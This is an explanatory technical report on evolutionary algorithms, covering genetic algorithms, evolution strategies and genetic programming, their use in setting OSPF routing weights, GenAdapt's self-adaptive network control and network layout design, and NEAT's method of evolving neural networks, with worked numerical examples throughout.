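# Evolutionary algorithms that design networks and software: how they work, how they fail and how they are evaluated

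## How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modeled loosely on Darwinian evolution. It scores a population of candidate solutions, selects those that do well, and uses them to produce new candidates that differ somewhat from their parents. Over many generations, the population gets better at whatever the score measures. Engineers have used the method to shape nozzles, draw up university timetables and schedule crews. Others use it to lay out communication networks, design neural networks and write programs. In some recent systems, a language model makes the changes that used to be random.

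Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, trace the idea of evolutionary algorithms to the 1950s. Three groups, two in the United States and one in Germany, built working versions in the 1960s and developed them separately for about fifteen years. These versions share the same basic loop, but researchers have treated them as dialects of one technology only since the early 1990s.

### The loop

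Before the loop can start, someone has to choose an encoding, which is the form in which the computer stores and varies a candidate: a bit string, say, or a list of numbers, or the text of a program. Someone also has to write the fitness function, the rule that turns a candidate's measured performance into a score. The code, simulator or physical test that runs the candidate and computes this score is the evaluator. After that the procedure is short:

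```
create a population of random candidates
score every candidate
repeat until the budget runs out or the best score stops rising:
    select parents, favouring high scores
    cross over pairs of parents to make children
    mutate the children at random
    score the children
    replace some or all of the old population with children
return the best candidate found
```

Each step of the algorithm can be done in several ways. The starting population is usually a random sample, spread as evenly as possible. Users may add designs they already know to be good, though Eiben and Schoenauer warn that a wrong bias is worse than none. Selection has to favour good candidates while still letting others become parents. Under roulette-wheel selection, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, so one outstanding candidate can take over the population very quickly. Tournament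 selection, which is now more common, draws a few candidates at random and makes the best of them a parent. Drawing more candidates each time favours high scorers more strongly.

If the children replace all the parents, the best design so far can be lost. Many versions therefore copy it unchanged into the next generation, a practice called elitism. Most runs stop after a fixed number of evaluations, or when the best score has not risen for some time. Open-ended evolution, which aims to keep producing new kinds of things, has no final solution to stop at.

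### Two generations by hand

*Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) illustrates the steps with three-bit strings, each scored by its number of ones. The example here uses six bits, which makes the effect of each step easier to see. The best of the 64 possible strings is 111111, but the algorithm works only from the scores.

This example uses a population of four and tournaments of two. Each bit flips with a probability of one in twelve, which gives an average of two flips per generation, and the children replace all the parents. The table shows one possible run, with each string's score in parentheses.

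| Stage | String 1 | String 2 | String 3 | String 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 110010 (3) | 011001 (3) | 000010 (1) | 100001 (2) | 2.25 |
| Parents | 110010 (3) | 011001 (3) | 110010 (3) | 100001 (2) | 2.75 |
| After crossover | 111001 (4) | 010010 (2) | 110001 (3) | 100010 (2) | 2.75 |
| After mutation: generation 1 | 111001 (4) | 010000 (1) | 110101 (4) | 100010 (2) | 2.75 |
| Parents | 111001 (4) | 110101 (4) | 110101 (4) | 100010 (2) | 3.5 |
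| After crossover | 111101 (5) | 110001 (3) | 110110 (4) | 100001 (2) | 3.5 |
| After mutation: generation 2 | 111101 (5) | 110001 (3) | 111110 (5) | 100000 (1) | 3.5 |

In the first round, 000010 loses its tournaments and drops out, while 110010 wins twice and becomes a parent twice. This raises the mean fitness from 2.25 to 2.75. Selection has created no new strings, since every parent is a copy of one already in the population.

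Crossover then cuts the first pair after the second bit and swaps the tails. The parents, 110010 and 011001, have three ones each, while one child has four and the other has two. Swapping tails cannot change the total number of ones in the pair, so the mean stays the same. However, the child with four ones combines good parts of both parents, and selection can discard the weaker child in the next round.

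No string in the starting population has a one in fourth place. Selection and crossover can't supply it, so without mutation no string could ever score above five. In the first round, mutation supplies the missing one by changing 110001 to 110101, while the other flip lowers a string's score. In the second round, crossover combines the new bit with the ones in 111001 to produce 111101. No string is perfect after two generations, but crossing 111101 and 111110 between the fifth and sixth bits would produce a perfect string in the third.

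### Fitness landscapes and local optima

Each six-bit string has six neighbours, the strings one flip away. The fitness landscape is the set of all candidates, their scores, and the single changes that connect them. When the score is the count of ones, the landscape is a single smooth hill, where every string except the best has a neighbour with a higher score. A hill climber, which keeps one candidate and accepts any change that improves it, would solve this problem without a population.

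A small change to the score can trap a hill climber. Suppose that a six-bit string scores one point for each 1, except that strings with exactly five ones score zero. Every string with four ones is then a local optimum, because all six strings that differ from it by one bit score less, although 111111 scores more. A hill climber that reaches one of these fifteen strings stays there. Mutation can still reach 111111 by flipping only the two zeros in one step, but if each bit has a one in twelve chance of flipping, this happens about once in 200 tries. Crossover can be far quicker if the population contains suitable strings. For example, three of the five possible cuts through 111100 and 001111 produce 111111. Once every string has become 111100, crossover no longer helps, because crossing identical strings changes nothing. Fitness can also be deceptive, which means that local improvements lead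 the search away from the best solution.

Premature convergence is the loss of diversity before the search has found a good solution. Eiben and Schoenauer point out that once a population has bunched together, the algorithm still has to score every member but no longer benefits from having many. Every search has to balance exploitation, which means looking near the best candidates so far, with exploration, which means trying distant ones in case there is a higher peak there. Selection exploits and reduces diversity, while mutation and crossover restore it, but too much mutation turns the search into a random walk. Some versions also lower the scores of candidates that resemble many others, so that the population spreads over several peaks.

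In practice, users find the balance between the two by trial, and Eiben and Schoenauer concede that even the effect of a single setting is often unpredictable. Vié and colleagues overstate the case when they credit genetic algorithms with an optimal balance. They cite a proof that the standard algorithm finds the best string as the number of iterations goes to infinity, provided that mutation never stops. Endless random guessing would also find it if it kept its best guess, and real runs are finite.

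### Why a score is enough, and what it costs

Many optimisation methods follow the gradient, which consists of the derivatives of the score with respect to every adjustable number and gives the direction of steepest improvement. These methods need a score that varies smoothly with those numbers and a way to compute or estimate the derivatives. The evolutionary loop needs neither, because selection only compares scores. The evaluator can therefore be a black box, such as a simulator, a set of software tests or a laboratory experiment.

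The first evolution strategy ran on hardware. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) describes an experiment from June 1964, part of the work of students at the Technical University of Berlin, with a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow. The method changed all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, then kept the new setting if it was no worse and otherwise returned to the old one. In these noisy conditions, it outperformed two strategies from numerical mathematics, one that adjusted a single variable at a time and one that followed an approximate gradient. *The Basics*, a chapter of a textbook on evolving neural networks, adds that when rewards arrive rarely, like a yearly bonus with no explanation, an estimated gradient may be mostly noise and might as well be ignored.

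The drawback is that each evaluation provides little information, because it returns only a single number. A 1971 analysis of the two-rule method found that, on two simple test functions, expected progress per step is inversely proportional to the number of variables.

According to Eiben and Schoenauer, evaluations account for 99% of the computation in most real-world problems. A population of 100 over 500 generations needs 50,000 evaluations, which would take nearly 35 days on one processor at one minute each. That is a single run, and a typical analysis covers more than fifteen because chance affects every step. Using many machines can shorten a run, since the members of a generation do not depend on one another and can be scored at the same time. *Automated Grammar-based Algebraic Multigrid Design With Evolutionary Algorithms* (2026), which evolves solvers for large systems of equations,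 still describes evaluation as the most computationally demanding step and spreads it over a computing cluster.

Evolution is usually the wrong tool when a good gradient is available. Eiben and Schoenauer call it a mistake to compete with strong numerical methods on problems that suit those methods. Evolutionary algorithms can also fail when there is no good gradient. *The Basics* compares several of them on the 100-dimensional Rastrigin function, a standard test function with many local optima. None reached the global optimum, though one came close.

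### Three families

Holland's *Genetic Algorithms* describes the family of evolutionary algorithms that he founded in the 1960s. A genetic algorithm encodes candidates as strings, traditionally of bits, and relies mainly on crossover. Mutation flips roughly one symbol in 10,000 to keep the population from becoming uniform. One of his examples is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. There are 64 possible histories of the last three rounds, so a strategy that responds to them can be encoded in 64 bits, one for the reply to each history. Robert Axelrod and Stephanie Forrest scored such strings by their average payoff. Starting from random strings, the algorithm soon found "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, and later a strategy that also exploited opponents who kept cooperating when it defected.

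Holland attributes the success of crossover to building blocks, small groups of symbols that raise the score and that crossover can bring together. This implies that an encoding should place symbols that work together close to each other, so that crossover is less likely to separate them. In a six-bit string, only one of the five possible cuts separates the first bit from the second, while all five separate the first from the last.

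Evolution strategies, developed in Berlin by Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, encode a candidate as a list of real numbers. Mutation adds to each number a random amount drawn from a bell curve, so most changes are small and a few are large. An early problem with discrete steps led to this choice. Beyer and Schwefel report that a 1965 thesis used such steps and found that the search could get stuck where all the nearest positions were worse. Selection keeps only the best μ candidates. In the (μ + λ) version, it chooses them from the μ parents and λ children together. In the (μ, λ) version, it chooses them from the children alone, even if the parents were better than every child.

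Genetic programming, which John Koza brought to prominence around 1990, encodes programs. Holland points out that mating or mutating the text of a program in FORTRAN, an early programming language, would usually not produce a working program. Genetic programming avoids this by storing each program as a tree of operations. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* gives the example max(x\*x, x+3\*y), where "max" is the root and x\*x and x+3\*y are its branches. Crossover swaps whole branches between trees, so the children remain well-formed and can be longer or shorter than their parents.

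Researchers disagreed for years about crossover. Those working on genetic algorithms considered it essential, while early evolution strategies mostly did without it. Rechenberg showed that crossover can speed up evolution substantially, but only if one counts generations rather than evaluations, which determine how much computation the user needs. Eiben and Schoenauer report general agreement that its usefulness depends on whether exchanging parts of solutions makes sense for the problem. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) still uses the old divisions between families of algorithms, although *GUIDE* (2007) had already treated them as historical differences that users could safely ignore.

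### Systems that optimise themselves

In this report, a self-optimising system is one that applies an evolutionary loop to its own configuration or code. An algorithm that only designs a nozzle does not qualify, because it leaves itself unchanged. Evolution strategies offer a modest example of self-optimisation. Each candidate carries its own mutation step size along with its design variables. To make a child, the algorithm first mutates the step size and then uses the new value to mutate the design, so a good design passes on the step size that produced it. This adaptation can fail, as in an early version that Beyer and Schwefel describe, which tended to shrink its steps whether or not this suited the problem. That failure led Schwefel to introduce other forms of selection.

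When the loop runs also affects how much harm a bad candidate can do. In a one-off design run, the search ends before anyone uses the result. If the evaluator is a simulator, bad candidates waste only computing time, and the user can repeat the run and keep the best result. Eiben and Schoenauer therefore welcome results that vary widely between runs in design work, as long as the average is not too bad. For day-to-day tasks such as control and scheduling, they require a good average and a small spread. The requirement is stricter still for a system that adapts during operation, because a poor variation does damage while people are depending on the system.

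Holland built one way of limiting that damage into his classifier systems, which consist of many rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". The rules compete for control, and those that win it gain strength if their action succeeds and lose strength if it fails. While the system runs, the genetic algorithm breeds new rules from strong ones and replaces the weakest with them. A new rule starts out weaker than its parents, so it controls the system only in situations where no strong rule applies.

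A program can optimise itself before or after release. A developer may let it tune its own settings, then check the result and freeze it before release. If the tuning continues after release, the program will run versions that nobody has checked.

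## Evolving routes and network layouts

Network designers use evolutionary algorithms to steer traffic over existing links and to decide which links to build. In both cases a program can score a candidate solution using a description of the network and its traffic, so the search needs no trials on real equipment. Much of the work on steering traffic concerns Open Shortest Path First (OSPF), a protocol that routers use to find paths inside a single provider's network.

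### Link weights and congestion

Under OSPF, the operator gives each link a whole number called its weight, and routers send traffic along the path with the smallest total weight. Where several paths tie, a router splits the traffic evenly among the outgoing links that lie on them. The operator therefore controls the routes only indirectly, through the weights. Raising the weight of a busy link can relieve it, but can also reroute traffic between many other pairs of sites and overload another link.

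Fortz and Thorup (2000), in *Internet Traffic Engineering by Optimizing OSPF Weights*, treated the choice of weights as an optimisation problem. The inputs are the network, the capacity of each link and a forecast of the traffic between every pair of sites. Their cost function sums a penalty for each link, which grows with the link's traffic at a rate that rises as the link fills. Sqalli, Sait and Asadullah (2011), in *OSPF Weight Setting Optimization for Single Link Failures*, give the rates as follows.

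| Load as a share of capacity | Cost of each extra unit of traffic |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 1 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 3 |
| 2/3 to 9/10 | 10 |
| 9/10 to 1 | 70 |
| 1 to 11/10 | 500 |
| Above 11/10 | 5,000 |

The cost stays finite above full capacity, so a search can tell a slightly overloaded network from a badly overloaded one.

Suppose that 12 units of traffic must travel from s to t. They can take a direct link or a two-link detour through a third site, a. Each link has a capacity of 10. If every link has a weight of 1, the direct path has a total weight of 1 and the detour has a total weight of 2, so all 12 units take the direct link. The first 3⅓ units add a penalty of 1 each, the next 3⅓ add 3 each and the next 2⅓ add 10 each. The last three units add 70, 500 and 5,000, which brings the total penalty to about 5,607.

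Giving the direct link a weight of 2 makes the two paths tie, so six units take each path. Each of the three links then has a cost of 11⅓, and the total falls to 34. With a weight of 3 or more, all the traffic takes the detour and overloads both of its links, for a total cost of about 11,213.

Ideal routing would send 6⅔ units directly and 5⅓ by the detour, which gives 32 instead of 34. OSPF can't produce this division because it splits traffic only evenly. If traffic could divide freely, finding the best routing would be a linear program, which standard methods solve exactly. Researchers therefore use the ideal routing's value as a lower bound for OSPF, and in this example the best weights come within about 6% of it.

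Finding the best weights is much harder. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2010), in *One More Weight is Enough*, cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete when routers split traffic evenly, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Operators can instead use rules of thumb, such as Cisco's suggestion to make each weight inversely proportional to the link's capacity. As Xu and colleagues point out, this rule ignores the expected traffic. In the example above, all links have the same capacity, so the rule gives them equal weights and the direct link is overloaded.

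### Searching with random keys

A random-key genetic algorithm stores each candidate as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, called keys, and a procedure called the decoder turns the list into a solution. Chaves, Resende and colleagues (2024), in *A Random-Key Optimizer for Combinatorial Optimization*, trace the idea to a 1994 algorithm for problems whose solutions are orderings, such as a tour of several cities. The decoder in that algorithm sorts the keys. The list 0.085, 0.277, 0.149, 0.332, 0.148 has its smallest key in first place and its next smallest in fifth, so the tour begins 1, 5 and continues 3, 2, 4. Swapping the tails of two lists of keys always produces a valid tour, whereas swapping the tails of the tours themselves can produce a child that visits one city twice and misses another.

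For OSPF, each link has one key. The decoder multiplies the key by the largest allowed weight and rounds up to get the link's weight. It then routes the forecast traffic along the least-weight paths, adds up the load on each link and computes the congestion cost. If the largest allowed weight is 20, the keys 0.08, 0.03 and 0.04 for the links s–t, s–a and a–t give the weights 2, 1 and 1, which is the solution that costs 34.

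The maximum allowed weight affects how easily the search finds such a solution. According to Chaves and colleagues, OSPF weights typically range up to 65,535. In the three-link network, only an exact tie splits the traffic, and random weights from that range produce a tie about once in 131,000 tries. With a maximum of 20, they produce one about once in 42. Between ties the fitness landscape is flat, since raising the direct link's weight from 3 to 30,000 changes no routes.

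A common variant, the biased random-key genetic algorithm, copies the best candidates, called the elite, into the next generation and adds some new random lists instead of mutating existing ones. Each remaining member of the new generation has one elite parent and one non-elite parent, and takes each key from the elite parent with a probability above one half.

A genetic algorithm for setting OSPF weights appeared in 2002. Its designers tested it on AT&T's Worldnet backbone with projected traffic and on twelve synthetic networks, and compared the results with common rules of thumb and the lower bound from linear programming. *A hybrid genetic algorithm for the weight setting problem in OSPF/IS-IS routing* (Buriol, Resende and colleagues, 2005) added a local improvement procedure that adjusts candidates' weights. Changing one weight usually alters only some of the shortest paths, so the evaluator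 updates those paths instead of recomputing all of them.

Buriol and colleagues report near-optimal solutions on real and synthetic test problems. This result supports combining evolution with local search, but it does not show how much the population contributes. Chaves and colleagues offer some reason to think that the encoding matters at least as much as the search method. The user of their software writes only the decoder, and the software runs eight search methods on the same keys, including simulated annealing, which needs no population. But they tested it on three other problems, not on OSPF weights.

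Measuring only congestion can also miss problems such as delay. Reis, Ritt and colleagues (2011), in *A biased random-key genetic algorithm for OSPF and DEFT routing*, applied the method to a second protocol, DEFT, which sends traffic over longer paths as well as the shortest ones, with an exponential penalty on the extra length. DEFT produced less congestion than OSPF but longer delays. An operator who carries voice calls might prefer OSPF because delay disrupts conversation.

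### Wrong forecasts and broken links

All these weights depend on a traffic forecast. Suppose the operator of the three-link network expects 12 units from s to t and gives the direct link a weight of 2, the best choice for that forecast. Instead, only 8 units arrive at s, and another 6 bound for t enter at a. Half of the 8 units pass through a and, together with the 6, fill the link a–t to capacity. The total cost is about 117, whereas with the default of equal weights it would have been 38.

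Fortz, Rexford and Thorup argue that operators can often find fixed weights that cope with both fluctuating traffic and link failures, without new equipment to measure loads and spread the measurements. To find such weights, the evaluator has to score each candidate on several scenarios.

Sqalli and colleagues measured how much this can help when a link fails. They used tabu search, which repeatedly changes a single solution and temporarily forbids recent moves to avoid returning to solutions it has already tried. Tabu search is not an evolutionary algorithm, but an evolutionary algorithm could use the same cost function. They took a benchmark network with 100 nodes and added a direct link between the two nodes that exchange the most traffic. They produced one set of weights by optimising the network with this link in place. For the other set, they optimised the network without the link,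 then put it back and tried each weight from 1 to 20 for it. The table gives the congestion cost for five levels of traffic, on the study's scale.

| Traffic level | Ordinary weights, link working | Ordinary weights, link failed | Failure-aware weights, link working | Failure-aware weights, link failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.320 | 2.743 | 1.329 | 1.343 |
| 9 | 1.448 | 1.494 | 1.480 | 1.487 |
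| 10 | 1.985 | 5.711 | 1.986 | 2.010 |
| 11 | 4.369 | 6.057 | 4.389 | 5.330 |
| 12 | 14.076 | 25.487 | 14.316 | 18.158 |

At level 10, the failure nearly tripled the cost under ordinary weights but barely changed it under failure-aware weights. The two sets of weights had almost the same cost while the link worked. At level 9, the failure-aware weights brought hardly any benefit. Sqalli and colleagues also tried minimising the average of the costs before and after the failure. At the highest level, this did worse than the failure-aware weights both before and after the failure.

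These gains apply to the loss of one link chosen in advance. Sqalli and colleagues regard that loss as the worst case, but they do not show that the same weights would still work well if a different link failed. Testing each candidate against every single-link failure in a network with 360 links would require 361 routing calculations, one for the intact network and one for each failure. Fortz and Thorup reduced this work by considering only failures of critical links.

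An operator could instead compute new weights after each failure. Sqalli and colleagues consider this cumbersome because it may mean changing the weight of every link. Changing weights can also disrupt traffic. Routers do not all switch at the same instant, and packets can travel in loops while some routers still calculate shortest paths from the old weights.

### Evolving the weight formula in operation

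In a software-defined network, a central program called the controller monitors the whole network and sets the forwarding rules for every switch. This makes it practical to change routes every few seconds. *Using Genetic Programming to Build Self-Adaptivity into Software-Defined Networks* (Li, Nejati and Sabetzadeh, 2023) describes GenAdapt, a system that uses such a controller to evolve the formula for link weights while the network is running. GenAdapt is self-optimising in the sense used here because its evolutionary loop changes the network's own control logic.

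Li and colleagues illustrate the advantage with six data streams that arrive one after another, with the same source and destination. Each takes up 30% of a link's capacity, and a link counts as congested above 80%. Three paths are available, with one, two and three links. With every weight fixed at 1, OSPF sends each stream down the direct link, so the third stream causes congestion. Moving that stream to another path helps only until the fourth arrives, because OSPF sends that one down the direct link too.

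A formula that takes account of load can avoid this. The example that Li and colleagues give is

weight = (1.5 × threshold)² / (1.5 × threshold − utilisation)²

rounded down to a whole number. With a threshold of 0.8, an empty link or one carrying a single stream has a weight of 1, while a link with two streams has a weight of 4. The third stream therefore takes the two-link path, which weighs 2. So does the fourth, after which each link on that path weighs 4. The fifth and sixth take the three-link path, which weighs 3, and no link carries more than two streams. One adaptation has prevented three further rounds of congestion.

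GenAdapt checks the network once a second and starts a search if any link exceeds the threshold. It encodes each formula as a tree, as genetic programming usually does. The trees combine the four arithmetic operations with constants, the bandwidth and delay of a link, its current utilisation and the threshold. Testing every formula on the live network would take too long, so the evaluator works on a snapshot. It removes enough streams to clear the congestion, reroutes them using the candidate formula and computes a score, where lower is better:

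```
if the busiest link is at or above the threshold:
    score = 2 + u/(u + 1)
otherwise:
    score = c/(c + 1) + d/(d + 1)
```

Here u is the utilisation of the busiest link, c is the number of link changes the rerouting requires, and d is the total delay on the links in use. Each fraction is less than 1, so any formula that clears the congestion scores better than any formula that does not. Counting link changes also helps to avoid disturbing more traffic than necessary.

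Li and colleagues intend disruption and delay to count equally, but the fractions in the score rise more slowly as the numbers grow. If the program counts delay in milliseconds, as the study does for its links, doubling the total from 100 to 200 adds only 0.005 to the score, while doubling the number of link changes from two to four adds 0.13. The search would then give far more weight to disruption than to delay.

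The population contains only ten formulas, and a search runs for up to 200 generations in densely connected networks and up to 500 in sparse ones. After each search, GenAdapt keeps the better half of the final population as half of the next search's starting population. New weights apply only to new streams, so existing streams keep their routes, except for the few that GenAdapt reroutes.

Li and colleagues compared GenAdapt with DICES, an earlier system that also responds to congestion but uses a genetic algorithm to reroute individual streams and leaves the weight formula unchanged. They tested both on 18 synthetic networks with 5 to 32 nodes, with 30 runs on each. They used a controller that real networks use, but emulated the networks in software. GenAdapt resolved the congestion in every run. DICES failed in some runs on four of the networks, including 20 of the 30 runs on one.

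GenAdapt also had significantly fewer episodes of congestion than DICES on 13 of the 18 networks. On a 17-node network with six separate paths, it averaged 2.4 episodes, compared with 5.7 for DICES. On the largest network, under the heavier of two traffic loads, both systems averaged about three. The effect on packet loss varied even more. In a 22-node network under the heavier load, DICES lost 24.6% of packets and GenAdapt lost 0.03%, but in an 8-node network DICES lost 33.6% and GenAdapt 32.6%. The difference in the 8-node network is statistically significant, but few users would notice it.

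The study also modelled a real emergency-management network with seven switches and 30 links, in which 28 streams start almost at once during a disaster such as a flood. Li and colleagues had to raise the streams' bandwidth by 30% to reproduce the congestion reported in earlier work. OSPF with Cisco's rule lost 36.5% of packets on average. Both adaptive systems cleared the congestion in all 30 runs, and their packet loss differed by only 0.4%, which could be due to chance. This test supports adapting to congestion, but only the synthetic networks provide evidence for evolving the formula instead of the individual routes.

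The search can take too long on larger networks. The snapshot is supposed to remain valid while the search runs, so Li and colleagues set a limit of one second. With 32 fully connected nodes, however, a search took about 2.7 seconds on average. They found that the time grows linearly with the number of links and conclude that the method scales to 50 fully connected nodes, but their fitted line implies nearly nine seconds at that size, and the traffic may have changed by then. Starting the search with formulas from a 5-node network of the same shape reduced the number of congestion episodes on larger networks, but it did not always make a single search faster.

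Rerouting can help only if another path has spare capacity. Another problem is that GenAdapt puts its chosen formula into use as soon as the search ends, before anyone could examine it. In a sample of 20 evolved formulas, the median had four operators, which an engineer could read, but the longest had 28.

### Choosing which links to build

Layout design starts with a set of sites and a price for each possible link. A typical task is to find the cheapest set of links that keeps all sites connected with a required probability, given that each link sometimes fails. One bit per possible link is enough to encode a layout.

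Four sites, A, B, C and D, lie at the corners of a square. A link along a side costs 10 and a diagonal link costs 14. Every link works 90% of the time, independently of the others. Six bits represent a layout, one for each of the links AB, BC, CD, DA, AC and BD, in that order. The table shows five of the 64 possible layouts.

| Layout | Bits | Cost | Probability that all sites are connected |
|---|---|---|---|
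| Three sides | 111000 | 30 | 0.729 |
| Square | 111100 | 40 | 0.948 |
| Triangle with D attached to C | 111010 | 44 | 0.875 |
| Square with one diagonal | 111110 | 54 | 0.977 |
| All six links | 111111 | 68 | 0.996 |

If the requirement is 0.95, the square with one diagonal is the cheapest layout that meets it.

Crossover can easily disconnect a network. The layouts 111000 and 000111 both connect all four sites with three links. Swapping their tails after the third bit produces 111111, which has every link, and 000000, which has none. One way to repair a disconnected child is to add links until it is connected. Repair saves evaluations, but it biases the search towards the layouts that its rule for adding links tends to produce.

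The alternative is a penalty, an amount added to a layout's cost that grows with its shortfall in reliability. The square misses the requirement by 0.0023 and costs 14 less than the cheapest layout that meets it. With a penalty of 1,000 per unit of shortfall, the square scores 42.3 against 54, so it wins despite missing the requirement. The penalty must exceed about 6,100 per unit for the right layout to win. But a very high penalty eliminates layouts like the square, which needs only one more link to become the best permitted layout. GenAdapt's score also uses a penalty, and the added 2 ensures that no formula that leaves congestion can win.

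Reliability also takes a lot of computation to calculate. With four sites, the evaluator can list every combination of working and failed links, but each additional link doubles the number of combinations. For larger networks, it can estimate reliability by simulation, repeatedly selecting failed links at random and counting how often the sites remain connected.

Such an estimate contains noise, and selection tends to favor candidates whose estimates are too good by chance. If the evaluator simulates the square 1,000 times, the standard error is about 0.007, three times the amount by which the square misses the requirement. The square will appear to meet the requirement about 40% of the time. If the population contains ten copies of it and the evaluator tests each separately, at least one will almost certainly pass. The search will then keep the square because it costs less than any layout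 that actually meets the requirement. Reducing the standard error to half the shortfall would take about 37,000 simulations per candidate. It takes less computation to use rough estimates for most candidates and retest the leading ones many times with fresh random numbers.

Pareto selection doesn't need a fixed requirement or penalty, which helps when nobody can say in advance how much reliability is worth. One layout dominates another if it is at least as good on both cost and reliability and better on one of them. The square dominates the triangle with D attached because it is cheaper and more reliable. None of the other four layouts in the table dominates another, so all four remain options. A common algorithm, NSGA-II, favours candidates that no other candidate dominates and, among candidates of equal rank, those with few others near them, so that the population spreads out along the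 trade-off. The operator can then see that moving from three sides to the full square adds far more reliability for 10 than adding a diagonal does for 14.

Pareto selection works less well with many objectives, because hardly any candidate dominates another, so there is little basis for choosing between them. Noisy estimates also make it less reliable, since a lucky one can make a poor layout appear undominated.

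If the network will use OSPF, the links that remain after a failure must carry the traffic as well as keep the network connected. In the three-link network from earlier, losing the direct link sends all 12 units through the detour and overloads both of its links whatever the weights, so only more capacity would help. Survivable design therefore has to choose links, capacities and weights together, and the evaluator has to route the traffic for each failure that the network should withstand.

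The number of possible layouts grows quickly too. Ten sites have 45 possible links and about 35 trillion possible layouts. In the early 2000s, researchers designed optical networks with up to 1,000 routers, using a genetic algorithm for the physical layout and other heuristics for the rest of the design. Nobody could compute the best design at that size, so the researchers compared their results with lower bounds.

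### Exact and learned alternatives

Small layout problems don't need an evolutionary algorithm. A computer can check all 64 layouts of the four-site network immediately, and for somewhat larger problems integer programming can often find the best layout and prove that it is the best. An evolutionary algorithm gives no such proof, so a good lower bound is valuable even when the search seems to have done well.

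Much of the difficulty in routing comes from OSPF's rule of splitting traffic evenly. Xu and colleagues show that this difficulty disappears if each link has a second weight. In one of their examples, one unit of traffic can take a direct link or a two-link detour, and every link has a capacity of 1. Sending two thirds of the traffic directly maximises the product of the unused capacities. Each link's first weight is the reciprocal of its unused capacity, so the direct link, with one third free, has a weight of 3, and each detour link, with two thirds free, has a weight of 1.5. Both paths therefore have a total weight of 3, and ordinary OSPF would send half of the traffic along each. With the second set of weights, the routers instead send twice as much traffic along the direct link as along the detour.

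Xu and colleagues prove that their protocol achieves optimal routing for a broad family of objectives. But routers would have to run the new protocol, whereas evolved weights work with the OSPF they already have. Reaching the optimum also still requires knowing the traffic.

Operators can also set up explicit paths with multiprotocol label switching (MPLS). In a mailing-list post, Shavitt (2001) pointed to an example in which OSPF with even splitting performs arbitrarily worse than MPLS, whatever weights the operator chooses, and concluded that setting weights could not replace MPLS. The example is a worst case, and the near-optimal results of Buriol and colleagues suggest that the gap was small on the networks they tested. An operator can check a particular network by comparing its best known weights with the lower bound for the same traffic.

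Li and colleagues suggest using machine learning to predict congestion, so that adaptation could start before a link crosses a fixed threshold. A learned model could also propose routes directly, which would move most of the computation from operation to training. Its predictions would depend on how closely new traffic resembled the training data, much as fixed weights depend on the forecast.

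## Evolving neural networks

A model that learned to propose routes would probably be a neural network, and evolutionary algorithms can design those too. A neural network consists of units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve or threshold. Hidden units lie between the inputs and the outputs.

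Evolution can set a neural network's weights, its wiring (which units exist and how they connect) or the learning procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Most networks learn their weights through backpropagation, which computes the gradient of the score with respect to every weight. Evolution needs no gradient, and it can also add or remove units, which a gradient cannot do directly.

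The learning procedure takes the most compute of the three to evolve, because the evaluator has to train at least one network with each candidate procedure before scoring it. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) cites several systems from 2022 onwards that evolve learning procedures. Optimizing the procedure by gradient descent instead would require passing a gradient back through every step of training, and over so many steps it can shrink to nothing or grow out of control.

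### Why crossover damages networks

Exclusive or (XOR) is a function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network can compute it with two hidden units. One computes OR, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and the other computes AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The output unit subtracts the AND signal from the OR signal and outputs 1 if the result exceeds one half.

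If each hidden unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights, the order of the units in the encoding doesn't change what the network computes, so [OR, AND] and [AND, OR] both compute XOR. But cutting the two lists in the middle and swapping their tails produces the children [OR, OR] and [AND, AND]. The first child computes OR, which is wrong for one of the four possible inputs. The second always outputs 0, which is wrong for two.

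A network with h interchangeable hidden units can be encoded in h! ways (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to h). Three units allow 6 encodings and ten allow 3,628,800. Two good parents may contain the same parts in different places, so crossover duplicates some and loses others. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, call this the competing conventions problem. It gets worse when the wiring also evolves, because the parents may differ in size and have no obvious correspondence. Some earlier systems avoided the problem by giving up crossover.

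### NEAT

Stanley and Miikkulainen's method, NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT), tracks the origin of each connection in a network. A genome lists the network's connections, each with a weight and an on/off switch. When a mutation creates a new connection, NEAT gives it the next number in a global count, and the connection keeps that number when offspring inherit it. If the same connection arises twice in one generation, both copies get the same number. Crossover then lines up the parents' connections by number instead of by position.

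Suppose two parents have input units 1, 2 and 3 and output unit 4. Their common ancestor gained hidden unit 5 when a mutation split the connection 2→4. The mutation disabled that connection and added 2→5 with a weight of 1 and 5→4 with the old connection's weight, so the network behaved much as before. Since then, parent A has gained the connection 1→5 and parent B the connection 3→5. The table shows one possible child if A has the higher score.

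| Number | Connection | Parent A | Parent B | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1→4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2→4 | off | off | off |
| 3 | 3→4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2→5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5→4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 1→5 | 0.3 | none | 0.3 |
| 7 | 3→5 | none | −0.7 | none |

The child takes each shared connection from either parent at random, and takes unshared connections only from the fitter parent. Matching connections by their position in the list would have treated 1→5 and 3→5 as two versions of the same connection, since both are sixth in their lists.

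NEAT also uses the numbers to measure how closely two networks are related. For small genomes, the distance between them can be calculated as the number of unshared connections plus 0.4 times the average difference between the shared weights. If the switched-off connection has the same weight in both parents, that average is 0.32 and the distance is 2.13. The threshold in most of the experiments was 3, so A and B belong to the same species.

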